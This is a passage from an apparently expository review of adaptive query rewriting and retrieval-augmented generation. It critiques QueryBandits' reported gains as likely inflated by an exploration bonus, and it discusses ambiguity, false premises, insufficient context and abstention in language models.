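| Always search repeatedly | 50.9% | 2.81 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Correct label for every question | 62.8% | 0.50 |

Adaptive-RAG matched the score of repeated searching with little more than a third as many searches. With a smaller answering model, FLAN-T5-XL, it scored 1.9 points lower but used less than half as many searches.

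The last row shows what better choices could have achieved. It is somewhat optimistic because the strategy was chosen using the results, so it benefits from lucky answers. In the tests with FLAN-T5-XL, T5 picked the correct label only 54.5% of the time. It did worst on questions that needed no search, recognising 30.5% of them. A version of T5 with 60 million parameters did almost as well as the one with 770 million, so a slightly larger classifier probably wouldn't solve the problem. T5 also receives only the question, which gives little information about what the answering model already knows.

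Skipping a search can prevent errors as well as save time. One question was which famous company had changed its logo to a flat, sans serif font in its first major redesign since 1999. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "Google" without searching. With a different method that did search, it answered "Microsoft", apparently because the documents misled it.

### Letting a language model choose

DMQR-RAG, by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to choose among four rewrites: a general cleanup, a list of keywords, an invented answer and a shortened version with only the core request. A prompt describes when each one is useful and gives examples, and the model picks which ones, and how many, to use for each question. The search also includes the original question.

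On FreshQA, the models used about 2.5 rewrites per question instead of all four. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points when Llama 3 8B chose and wrote the rewrites, and by 0.7 points when GPT-4 did. FreshQA has 600 questions, so those gains amount to about 13 and 4 more correct answers.

Even those small gains may come from using fewer rewrites, whichever ones the model leaves out. Li and colleagues picked FreshQA for this test because using all four rewrites seemed to retrieve too many irrelevant documents, and dropping the general cleanup from every question had already raised Llama's accuracy by 0.8 points. They do not report a comparison with two or three rewrites picked at random, which would have tested whether the model's choices matter.

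Deciding whether to rewrite at all may be easier than choosing a rewrite. Shanian and colleagues built a router that uses a confidence score to decide when a search needs rewrites. In simulation on company documents, it achieved about half the improvement of combining all their rewrites, at less than 40% of the rewriting cost. It also raised the F1 of the final answers by 1.9 points over searching with the original question. The router stopped rewriting in cases where it made the results worse, which QueryBandits' five options don't allow.

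### Sorting questions by type

*CAR-RAG* (Petrova, Koriakov and State, 2025) sorts car-repair questions into four types: factual, causal, diagnostic and comparative. It combines an ordinary search with one that adds words such as "why" and "cause". The researchers set the weights by hand, giving the ordinary search 80% for factual questions, 20% for causal questions and 50% for diagnostic questions.

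They tested it on 706 questions from a car-repair forum, using highly rated replies as reference answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and a program split them into claims. The program classed a claim as contradicted if it conflicted with the reference answer, and as unverifiable if the reference answer neither confirmed nor contradicted it.

| Method | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Supported |
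|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 15.7% | 53.6% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary search | 8.4% | 13.6% | 78.0% |
| CAR-RAG | 6.4% | 19.8% | 73.8% |

CAR-RAG gave fewer answers that contradicted the reference, but it made more claims that could not be confirmed from it. Some of those claims may be true, since a forum reply doesn't cover everything about a car. Petrova and colleagues argue that contradicted claims are more dangerous, and their scoring formula penalises them 2.5 times as heavily as unverifiable ones. But even with that penalty, applying the formula to these totals gives 43.4 for ordinary search and 38.0 for CAR-RAG.

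CAR-RAG had its largest lead over ordinary search on diagnostic questions, where it scored 90.1% against 88.2%. It led by only 0.2 points on causal questions, to which the extra words seem best suited, and trailed by 2.5 points on comparative questions. Petrova and colleagues did not test an equal mix for every type of question, so it is hard to say whether sorting the questions helped.

### Using the answering model's own state

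The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that a system can ask a model whether it knows the answer, but that models judge this poorly. It describes agreement between answers to different versions of a question as a more reliable signal.

Abdaljalil, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, use agreement to decide when to change a question, and the model's internal activity to decide how. The model first answers the question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The program then calculates their entropy, a measure of disagreement:

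E = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, E is 0. If they split eight to two, E is 0.50 and SAFE leaves the question alone. A seven-to-three split gives 0.61, which is just above the threshold of 0.6, so SAFE adds a note to the question.

SAFE writes the note using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into features with readable descriptions. It looks for features that are active for the answer but not for the question. If any seem unrelated to the question, the note is an instruction to ignore them. Otherwise, it is an instruction to consider the most relevant ones. SAFE then checks the entropy again and repeats the process up to three times.

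One test question was which London station to use to get to Hogwarts in real life. Gemma 2 9B, an open model, first suggested Platform 9¾ at King's Cross. After SAFE added a note to ignore references to Harry Potter, Gemma replied that no real station goes there.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, SAFE raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 31.6% to 41.0%. Llama gained 3.1 and 1.6 points on two sets of medical questions. Gemma gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points on the three tests. Each test had 400 questions, so Gemma's largest gain was only about seven more correct answers.

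When Abdaljalil and colleagues removed the entropy check and added one round of notes to every question, Gemma's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 63.6% to 52.0%. This is good evidence that choosing which questions to change can matter a lot.

There is less evidence that the internal features were worth using. On TruthfulQA, Gemma scored 65.4% with SAFE and 64.0% when the note simply told it to think carefully. On the two medical sets, SAFE led the simple note by 1.3 and 0.5 points.

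Lower entropy also doesn't guarantee a true answer. enChIP is a method for isolating a chosen stretch of DNA along with the molecules bound to it. When asked what enChIP is, Gemma first described a machine-learning platform. After SAFE added a note, Gemma described a technology based on microfluidic chips. The entropy fell from 2.16 to 1.10, but both answers were false.

SAFE is also harder to deploy than QueryBandits. It needs at least ten answers to every question and access to the model's internal activity, which commercial models such as GPT-4o don't provide. A company could still use the entropy check with those models, because it needs only the text of the answers.

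### How much better selection could be

These systems use different tests, so their signals are hard to compare. Le, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Route Me If You Can*, built a shared benchmark for choosing between rewrites of search queries. It stores 619,905 results, covering 11 options for each of 3,757 queries across every combination of five language models as rewriters and three retrievers. Researchers can test a new selection method on it without rerunning the searches.

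No option was best for every query, and picking the best one each time would have done substantially better than any fixed rewrite. The selection methods that Le and colleagues tested achieved only part of that improvement. The ranking of these methods also changed from one retriever to another, so a method that chooses well for one search engine may need retraining for another.

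## What the feature-based experiments show

Cho and colleagues report that QueryBandits beat the unrewritten question 87.5% of the time. This is not strong evidence for letting a question's wording guide the rewrite, because the results in the 2026 version of their paper are inconsistent, most likely because the learners' scores include bonus points for using a variety of rewrites. Without those points, QueryBandits did about as well as leaving every question alone.

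### Fifteen ways to treat a question

The experiments used 13 public datasets of trivia, school science, mathematics, common sense and reading questions. Three datasets appear in two formats, which makes 16 scenarios with about 1,050 questions each. GPT-4o answered all the questions without searching for documents.

Cho and colleagues compared 15 policies for handling a question. One left the question alone, five always used the same rewrite, and nine were bandits that learned which rewrite to use. Six of the bandits received the 17 features of each question. The other three received no information about the question, so they could learn that simplifying works well on a dataset, but not that it works badly on questions with superlatives.

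### Questions chosen for their sensitivity to wording

The researchers used a filtered subset of each dataset. GPT-4o first answered each question in its original wording and in five perturbations, which are rewordings meant to keep the meaning. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-4o got the original right and one to three of the perturbations wrong. QueryBandits then received one of the perturbations instead of the original.

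This filter gives rewriting an unusually good chance to help. It removes questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer in their original form, which probably include most of those about facts it never learned, and questions that it could answer in any wording. Each remaining question has several wordings that GPT-4o answered correctly at least once, so a rewrite only has to be similar to one of them.

Watson and colleagues found that only 23% of questions that came with a passage had one to three failed rewordings. But WikiQA, one of Cho and colleagues' datasets, has only about 1,500 questions, so about 70% of them would have had to pass the filter to supply 1,050, unless the 1,050 included several wordings of the same question.

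### The reported gains

The table shows each policy's average score across the 16 scenarios (labeled "accuracy" in the 2026 version) and how often it earned a higher reward than not rewriting the query. The researchers ran both Thompson sampling and EXP3, another learning algorithm, with and without the features.

| Policy | Average score | Beat no rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 0.681 | |
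| Paraphrase | 0.682 | 44.9% |
| Simplify | 0.682 | 50.1% |
| Disambiguate | 0.661 | 42.4% |
| Clarify terms | 0.658 | 38.2% |
| Expand | 0.619 | 27.2% |
| Thompson sampling, without features | 0.722 | 81.7% |
| Thompson sampling, with features | 0.766 | 87.5% |
| EXP3, without features | 0.756 | 86.5% |
| EXP3, with features | 0.727 | 83.8% |

Thompson sampling with features scored 8.5 points higher than no rewrite. It had the best score in eight of the 16 scenarios, and two versions of LinUCB split the other eight. The winning method's lead over no rewrite ranged from 5.8 points on OpenBookQA (science questions) to 12.6 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions).

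In their abstract, Cho and colleagues say that QueryBandits outperforms paraphrasing by 42.6% and expansion by 60.3%. These figures are percentage-point differences between win rates (87.5 − 44.9 and 87.5 − 27.2), not percentage increases in right answers.

To test whether the features matter, Cho and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with and without them. Adding the features raised the score by 4.4 points, and they conclude that the features carry useful information. But adding features to EXP3 lowered its score by 2.9 points. Without features, EXP3 came within a point of the best result in the table, even though it used no information about the question.

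### Why a blind learner should not do this well

Suppose simplifying earns an average of 0.68 on a dataset and expanding earns 0.62. A blind learner that uses each rewrite half the time should average 0.65, because the questions it simplifies are no different, on average, from those it expands. For five rewrites, its expected score is

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + p₃μ₃ + p₄μ₄ + p₅μ₅

where μ is a rewrite's average score and p is the share of questions that receive it. The shares add up to 1, so the result can't be higher than the largest μ. A blind learner can at best match the best fixed rewrite.

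Each bandit started afresh in every scenario, so one that ignored the questions' features could still settle on paraphrasing for one dataset and simplifying for another. Even if it used the best fixed rewrite in each scenario from the first question, it would average only about 0.69, whereas EXP3's reported score is 0.756. With nearly 17,000 questions, chance would rarely move the average by even 0.01.

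### Totals above the maximum

The 2026 version also reports regret, which is the reward of the best available rewrite minus the reward the policy obtained. Average reward plus average regret should therefore equal the average best available reward, which is the same for every policy in a given scenario.

The fixed policies pass this check. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the score plus the regret is 0.911 both for no rewrite and for expansion. Thompson sampling with features fails the check, as these six scenarios show. Each cell gives the score plus the regret.

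| Scenario | No rewrite | Thompson sampling with features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.808 + 0.103 = 0.911 | 0.895 + 0.115 = 1.010 | 0.099 |
| SciQ, multiple choice | 0.775 + 0.140 = 0.915 | 0.867 + 0.141 = 1.008 | 0.093 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.807 + 0.099 = 0.906 | 0.852 + 0.151 = 1.003 | 0.097 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.735 + 0.160 = 0.895 | 0.793 + 0.188 = 0.981 | 0.086 |
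| BoolQ | 0.547 + 0.219 = 0.766 | 0.673 + 0.186 = 0.859 | 0.093 |
| WikiQA | 0.498 + 0.137 = 0.635 | 0.590 + 0.141 = 0.731 | 0.096 |

The reward for a question can't exceed 1, so the average best reward can't either. Three of the totals (score plus regret) for Thompson sampling exceed 1, and rounding could account for only about 0.001 of each. A genuine improvement would raise the score and lower the regret by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. But in all 16 scenarios, the total for the highest-scoring bandit is between 0.086 and 0.099 above the total for no rewrite.

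### A bonus for variety

An excess of just under 0.1 has an obvious candidate. Cho and colleagues define an "exploration-adjusted reward", which adds a bonus to the reward for each question:

adjusted reward = reward + 0.1 × H

H is the entropy of the rewrites the policy has used so far, scaled from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the policy has always used the same rewrite and 1 if it has used all five equally often. The bonus is therefore at most 0.1, and it is zero for a policy that always uses the same rewrite.

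The contextual bandits, which receive features, spread their choices widely. In a typical scenario, they used their most common rewrite for 25% to 30% of the questions and two or three others for 15% to 25% each. If the shares were 28%, 22%, 20%, 17% and 13%, H would be 0.98 and the bonus 0.098. The bonus would be a little lower early in a run, before the policy had tried every rewrite. A bonus of this size closely matches the excess in the totals.

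A learner that varied its choices less should also have a smaller excess over the no-rewrite total. Thompson sampling without features, which tended to favour one rewrite, scored 0.887 on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with a regret of 0.084. These add up to 0.971, which is 0.065 above the total for no rewrite. The version with features was 0.097 above it.

If the scores do include the bonus, subtracting a policy's regret from the average best reward gives its score without the bonus. That average is 0.825, judging by the policies that earn no bonus.

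| Policy | Reported score | Average regret | Score without the apparent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 0.681 | 0.144 | 0.681 |
| Paraphrase | 0.682 | 0.143 | 0.682 |
| Thompson sampling, without features | 0.722 | 0.147 | 0.678 |
| Thompson sampling, with features | 0.766 | 0.153 | 0.672 |
| EXP3, without features | 0.756 | 0.163 | 0.662 |
| EXP3, with features | 0.727 | 0.157 | 0.668 |

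The averages in this table are recalculated from the 16 scenarios, because most of the averages printed in the 2026 version don't match its rows. For Thompson sampling with features, the printed average regret is 0.160, but the rows average 0.153. The recalculated averages are probably right, because they give totals of 0.825 or 0.826 for no rewriting and for each of the five fixed rewrites.

The correction resolves both puzzles. EXP3 without features no longer beats the best fixed rewrite. Its score of 0.662 is almost the same as the five fixed rewrites' average of 0.660, which is what a program would score by picking among them at random. The features also no longer give one algorithm a large gain while hurting the other. They now lower Thompson sampling's score by 0.6 points and raise EXP3's by 0.6 points.

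Thompson sampling with features is about one point below no rewrite. It had lower regret than no rewrite in only three of the 16 scenarios, and its largest advantage was 3.3 points, on BoolQ. The 2026 version reports that LinUCB raised GPT-4o's score on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 0.807 to 0.888, but the correction lowers LinUCB's score to 0.792. The best policy on those questions was to simplify every one, which scored 0.834.

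### The explanation from exploration

All of this is an inference from printed tables, and Cho and colleagues explain some of the pattern differently. They acknowledge that the contextual bandits rarely have the lowest regret and attribute this to exploration, which they say slightly raises regret early on in return for higher accuracy at the end.

The regret and accuracy figures could add up to more than 1 without any bonus if regret was calculated over the whole run and accuracy only near the end, because the two would then cover different sets of questions. But this wouldn't explain how EXP3 without features beats the best fixed rewrite by nearly seven points, which it can't do however long it trains.

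The features would also have to be very informative. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, choosing the best rewrite every time would gain 9.6 points over not rewriting. LinUCB's reported gain is 8.7 points, about 90% of that maximum, using only 17 yes-or-no tags, which don't describe the mathematics.

The totals for whole runs are also more consistent with "accuracy" including the bonus. Thompson sampling with features collected an adjusted reward of 819.04 over about 1,050 questions, against 729.20 for no rewrite. Its lead of 0.086 per question is almost the same as its lead of 0.085 in "accuracy". If only the adjusted reward included the bonus, the two leads should differ by nearly 0.1, unless a large late improvement happened to make up the difference.

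The leads would also match if neither figure included the bonus, and the reported gain would then be real. But that would not explain EXP3's score or the totals above 1.

The bonus doesn't explain every discrepancy. The regret for no rewrite is 225.85 over a whole run, or about 0.215 per question, but the breakdown by scenario puts it at 0.144. A policy that never rewrites earns no bonus, so the researchers must have defined the best available reward differently in the two tables. Thompson sampling with features also has 40% less regret than no rewrite in the whole-run figures, but more regret than no rewrite in the breakdown.

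Cho and colleagues' reproducibility statement refers readers to the prompts, features and settings printed in the paper, and doesn't mention any code. Publishing the raw reward for each question would show whether the results reflect a bonus added to nearly every score. Their significance tests can't show this, because such a bonus would look highly significant too.

### What the win rate measures

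The 87.5% win rate probably has the same flaw. A policy wins on a question if its reward is strictly higher than the reward for no rewrite, so identical answers should tie. If the bandit's reward includes a bonus of about 0.09, the bandit wins on all those questions instead. It also wins when its answer is slightly worse, for example because the answer matches fewer words of the reference answer.

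The average score rose by only 0.085, so if seven out of eight questions really improved, most of the improvements were probably tiny. Adding a small constant to nearly every score would produce both numbers.

EXP3 without features mixes the five fixed rewrites without regard to the query, so its win rate should be close to a weighted average of theirs, which range from 27.2% to 50.1%. Its reported win rate is 86.5%, more than 36 points above the best fixed rewrite. Picking better rewrites for each dataset might explain some of that difference, but could hardly explain all of it.

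Cho and colleagues also take the variety of the bandits' choices as a sign that the bandits tailored rewrites to the questions. But with only about 210 results per rewrite, a bandit's choices may vary because it hasn't yet identified the best rewrite, so variety alone doesn't show that it chose well.

### Fixed rewrites against no rewrite

The bonus doesn't affect the comparison between fixed rewrites and no rewrite, because none of these policies receives it. The table shows each rewrite's average gain or loss in points, along with its best and worst scenarios. The scenario figures come from differences in regret.

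| Rewrite | Average change | Best scenario | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | +0.1 | SQuAD, free answers: +2.8 | TruthfulQA, multiple choice: −1.6 |
| Simplify | +0.1 | BoolQ: +2.7 | MathQA: −2.2 |
| Disambiguate | −2.0 | BoolQ: +2.0 | PIQA: −8.0 |
| Clarify terms | −2.3 | BoolQ: +2.2 | OpenBookQA: −6.8 |
| Expand | −6.2 | BoolQ: +0.7 | OpenBookQA: −18.1 |

Paraphrasing and simplifying made no difference overall, and the other three rewrites made answers worse. This is quite strong evidence against fixed rewrites, because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-4o could answer when they were worded well. On a more ordinary set of questions, there would have been fewer errors for rewriting to fix and more correct answers for it to spoil.

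Expansion lowered scores most on multiple-choice questions. Scores fell by 18.1 points on OpenBookQA and 16.8 on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, but by only 0.3 on HotpotQA, where the model writes its own answer. If GPT-4o added details to a question without seeing the answer options, those details might have conflicted with the correct option.

Every fixed rewrite helped on BoolQ. The smaller gains and losses elsewhere are less certain, because with about 1,050 questions per scenario, a score could easily shift by a point or two by chance. These results are only for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may respond differently to these prompts.

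There seems to be room for a better way to choose a rewrite. The average best reward of 0.825 is about 14 points above both no rewrite and the best fixed rewrite. Some of that gap probably comes from having several tries, as it did with GPT-3.5. The researchers did not measure how much of the gap would close if the model answered the same wording several times.

### Memorised questions or clear questions

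In another experiment, Cho and colleagues used the datasets' original wording and gave the bandits a sixth option, leaving the question unchanged. The contextual bandits soon chose this option almost every time. The bonus can't have caused this result, because a policy that settles on one option loses most of its bonus.

Cho and colleagues infer that GPT-4o had memorised the questions. All the datasets were public well before GPT-4o's release, so its training data probably included many of them. The model might answer a memorised question correctly only in its familiar wording, which would make any rewrite harmful. They therefore used perturbed questions in the main experiments.

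Some independent evidence points to memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a search for copies of 513 questions from MMLU, one of the 13 datasets, found 13.8% to be contaminated, meaning they had probably leaked into training data. This raised accuracy by an estimated 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 points. The largest drops were in law and ethics, which had high contamination rates, at 19.8 points each.

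An advantage of a few points would be enough for a bandit to favour the original wording. But indirect wording can also make a question harder for a model that has never seen it. With 100 questions over six subjects, each subject has only about 17, so a loss of 19.8 points is about three questions per model.

A simpler explanation is that the original questions were already clear. People had written or selected them for a test, so a rewrite had little to improve and could still introduce a mistake. The selection rule may also have favoured the original wording. If Cho and colleagues applied it in this experiment too, they kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly as originally worded and incorrectly in at least one rewording. That would nearly guarantee that the original wording scored best, whether or not GPT-4o had memorised anything.

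Faghih and colleagues found cases in which a model answered a paraphrase correctly but not the original question, which memorisation also doesn't easily explain. They argue that some apparent signs of contamination are really sensitivity to wording. Cho and colleagues could not have seen many such cases in their main experiments, because they removed every question that GPT-4o got wrong in its original form.

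The paper's main argument for memorisation is that rewriting began to help once the questions were perturbed. This argument is much weaker if the gains came from the bonus. Paraphrasing and simplifying perturbed questions did no better than leaving them unchanged, even though GPT-4o can't have memorised the exact perturbed wording. The main experiments didn't let the bandits leave a question unchanged, so they don't show whether the bandits would have preferred that option there too.

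A better test would compare models, as in the design set out in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026). Each model answers both the original question and a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, unless it has memorised the original, in which case it should do better on that one. Researchers could also test QueryBandits on clear questions written after GPT-4o's training ended. If the bandits still usually left those questions unchanged, memorisation couldn't be the reason.

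### Other attempts to choose

Watson and colleagues studied the same kind of features but did not test any rewrites, so their study doesn't fill the gap. The effects of some features, including whether a question needs specialist knowledge, varied between datasets and models. A bandit trained on one group of questions may therefore learn weights that don't apply to another.

Predicting which rewrite will help has also been difficult in tests on search systems. Kotte's program for spotting harmful rewrites had an AUC of 0.593, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

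*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) tested query rewriting on 1,005 questions about research papers from the Qasper dataset. The best single policy built on a larger rewriting model reached an F1 of 40.9%. Choosing the better of two standard rewrites for each question after seeing the results would have reached 46.6%, and choosing the best of six options would have reached 58.7%. An LLM that saw only the question could not reliably make these choices, and using a larger rewriting model did not solve the problem.

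Choosing instructions by subject has worked better. *SkillQR* (2026) describes an experiment on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning to find the right documents. One version used the same general instruction throughout, which was to generate helpful information. The other used special instructions that people wrote for coding and mathematical theorems. For questions about Pony, a programming language, the instruction was to generate the relevant syntax and explain how to use it. The average nDCG@10 was 30.4 with the general instruction and 33.0 with the special ones.

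Scores recovered strongly on a set of programming puzzles where the general instruction had lowered them. Both versions used the same rewriting model, so the gain came from the instructions. But people wrote those instructions for each subject, and the system didn't have to choose which one a question needed. The useful information was also about the subject and the documents being searched, whereas QueryBandits relies mostly on grammar and vocabulary.

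## Errors that rewording cannot remove

Even a rewriter that always found the best wording would leave some false answers. A question may have several meanings that only the user can choose between, or it may assume something untrue. The facts may also be missing from both the model and the retrieved documents, in which case the model can either guess or decline to answer.

Simhi and colleagues separate errors a model makes because it lacks a fact from errors it makes despite having it. They adjusted the internal activity of three small models to make their answers more accurate. This corrected up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge, but fewer than 8% of those made for lack of a fact. They did not test rewording, but it probably has a similar limit, because a reworded question doesn't add the missing fact either.

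### Questions only the user can settle

"Who played Annie?" could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film, each with a different actress. A rewriter that adds "in the 1982 film" will get a clear answer, but the wrong one for a user who meant the 2014 film. Unless an earlier turn in the conversation mentions the year, the system has to ask the user which film they mean or guess.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested how often models ask clarifying questions. They sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Annotators had marked 575 of these as ambiguous and split them into 2,460 more specific questions, or about 4.3 meanings each. A rewriter that picked a meaning at random would therefore match the user's less than a quarter of the time. Actual rewriters should do better than chance, because most people probably mean the best-known film or person.

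Ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded to the questions. Typically, more than 95% of responses contained an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Retrieved passages made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. They raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions, but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that ambiguous questions gained less because answering them requires knowing the user's intention, which no document contains.

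One study concludes that models recognise ambiguity but rarely act on it. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But several also flagged more than half of the clear ones, so some of this apparent awareness is a tendency to call questions ambiguous. The study's main test also told the models to answer, which would have discouraged them from asking for clarification. Newer models may behave differently.

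*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models and found that people seldom asked for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous. Most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, to keep the conversation short, and only one case caused a problem later. Models built to reason at length asked more often than other models.

A chatbot that asked about every vague word would quickly become tiresome, so it could ask only when the likely meanings have different answers and a mistake would matter. For "Who played Annie?", it could name all three actresses instead of asking.

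### Questions that assume something false

"Who is the musician that developed neural networks?" and "Which musician invented neural networks?" both assume that a musician developed them. Cho and colleagues' prompts tell the rewriter to keep the user's meaning, so it will usually keep a false premise too.

A rewriter with more freedom could turn the premise into a neutral question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested how much the framing matters by presenting models with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each framed in five ways. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the neutral version asked the model to verify the claim, while the most forceful version demanded a report confirming it.

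The table shows how often two models gave an accurate reply with reasoning switched on. An accurate reply agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one.

| How the user put the claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro, false claims | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true claims | GPT-5 Mini, false claims | GPT-5 Mini, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 84.0% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 68.6% |
| Tentative belief | 79.2% | 84.0% | 71.1% | 76.9% |
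| Accepted fact | 76.4% | 86.1% | 66.7% | 78.2% |
| Request for a supporting article | 70.3% | 88.9% | 61.4% | 71.8% |
| Demand for a supporting report | 58.8% | 91.4% | 63.3% | 75.0% |

Averaged over all five wordings, the reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. They did somewhat better than the same models without reasoning.

Neutral wording helped with false claims but made the models less likely to confirm true ones. If a rewriter reworded every claim presented as an "accepted fact" as a neutral question, Gemini 2.5 Pro would gain 7.6 points on false claims and lose 5.8 on true ones. GPT-5 Mini would gain 12.5 and lose 9.6. Overall accuracy would rise by only one or two points in this collection, where roughly half of the claims are false.

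False premises are less common in ordinary use. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found a false premise in about 13 of 100 questions that people had asked chatbots. At that rate, the same neutral rewrite would lower accuracy by about four points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-5 Mini. These estimates are rough because they combine two studies with different kinds of questions.

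The usual alternative is to list a question's premises, check each one, and then answer. Wang and colleagues tested several versions of this method and found that those that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones. They scored the replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores by how common each kind of question is:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

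With these weights, a method improves the overall score only if it loses less than about 0.15 points on true premises for each point it gains on false ones. None of the methods met this condition, and simply answering the question scored best overall.

Fact-checking was the weak part. Wang and colleagues gave models premises that people had already identified, so the models only had to judge whether each was true. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false premises in a set of synthetic questions and accepted 76% of the true ones. If it checked 100 premises, 13 of them false, it would catch about 12 false premises and wrongly reject about 21 true ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 36 of 116 true premises.

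The 13% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 questions, and earlier studies of natural questions found 21% and 25%. Wang and colleagues note that false premises may be more common in medicine and law. Their formula gives equal weight to errors on both kinds of question, although reinforcing a patient's false belief about cancer could do far more harm than questioning a true one. A careful check may therefore be worthwhile in medicine even if it lowers the average score.

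### Evidence that does not settle the question

A better query can find a document that the original question missed, but it can't find one that isn't in the collection. The search may also return pages on the right subject that don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what models do in that case, and defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question.

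Rashtchian and Juan (2025) illustrate the definition in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* with a question about the "Page Not Found" error. The question is based on the premise that the code 404 comes from a room number, and asks which laboratory the room was in. A passage that places Room 404 at CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient. Sufficient text can still be wrong because the definition requires only a plausible answer. For the same reason, a program can check for sufficiency without a reference answer.

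Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and retrieved texts. The labelers judged the text sufficient to answer the question in 63 pairs and insufficient in 52. The table shows how four models responded.

| Model | Sufficient text: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient text: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
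| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

All four models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient text, but three of them still answered more than a third of those questions wrongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost never wrong when the text was sufficient, but it was wrong more often when the text was insufficient.

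Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict for some models. On these 52 questions, the rule would have prevented 21 wrong answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro but also blocked five right ones. For GPT-4o, it would have prevented only eight wrong answers and blocked 12 right ones. On three larger datasets, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, often because they had learned the answer in training.

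Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. A small statistical model used both to predict hallucinations, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. For the same number of questions answered, this raised the share of right answers by up to 10% compared with using the language model's confidence alone. On some datasets it made little or no difference.

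Rashtchian and Juan also report that adding context can increase hallucinations. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, which are probably harder.

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain less often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing 400 of the answers with "I don't know" where the text was insufficient. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples may have taught it to answer nearly every question. *ERA* (2026) describes training that penalises both unsupported answers and needless abstentions.

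Prompts can also make a model abstain too often. In one test from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was told to answer only from the supplied passages, which were true but off topic. It abstained in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer correctly without documents. With no documents, it correctly answered that the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied "Not enough information" when an ordinary search missed the answer.

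False evidence is harder to handle than missing evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same study and reports that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. A better query wouldn't solve this, since a page with the wrong date can match the question as well as a page with the right one.

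### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because training and testing reward guessing. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 30% confident in its best answer. If it answers, its expected score is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Abstaining scores zero, so the model should guess. The same is true at 1% confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each error. If p is the model's confidence, the expected score for answering is

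p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for a guess at 30% confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score for guessing | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

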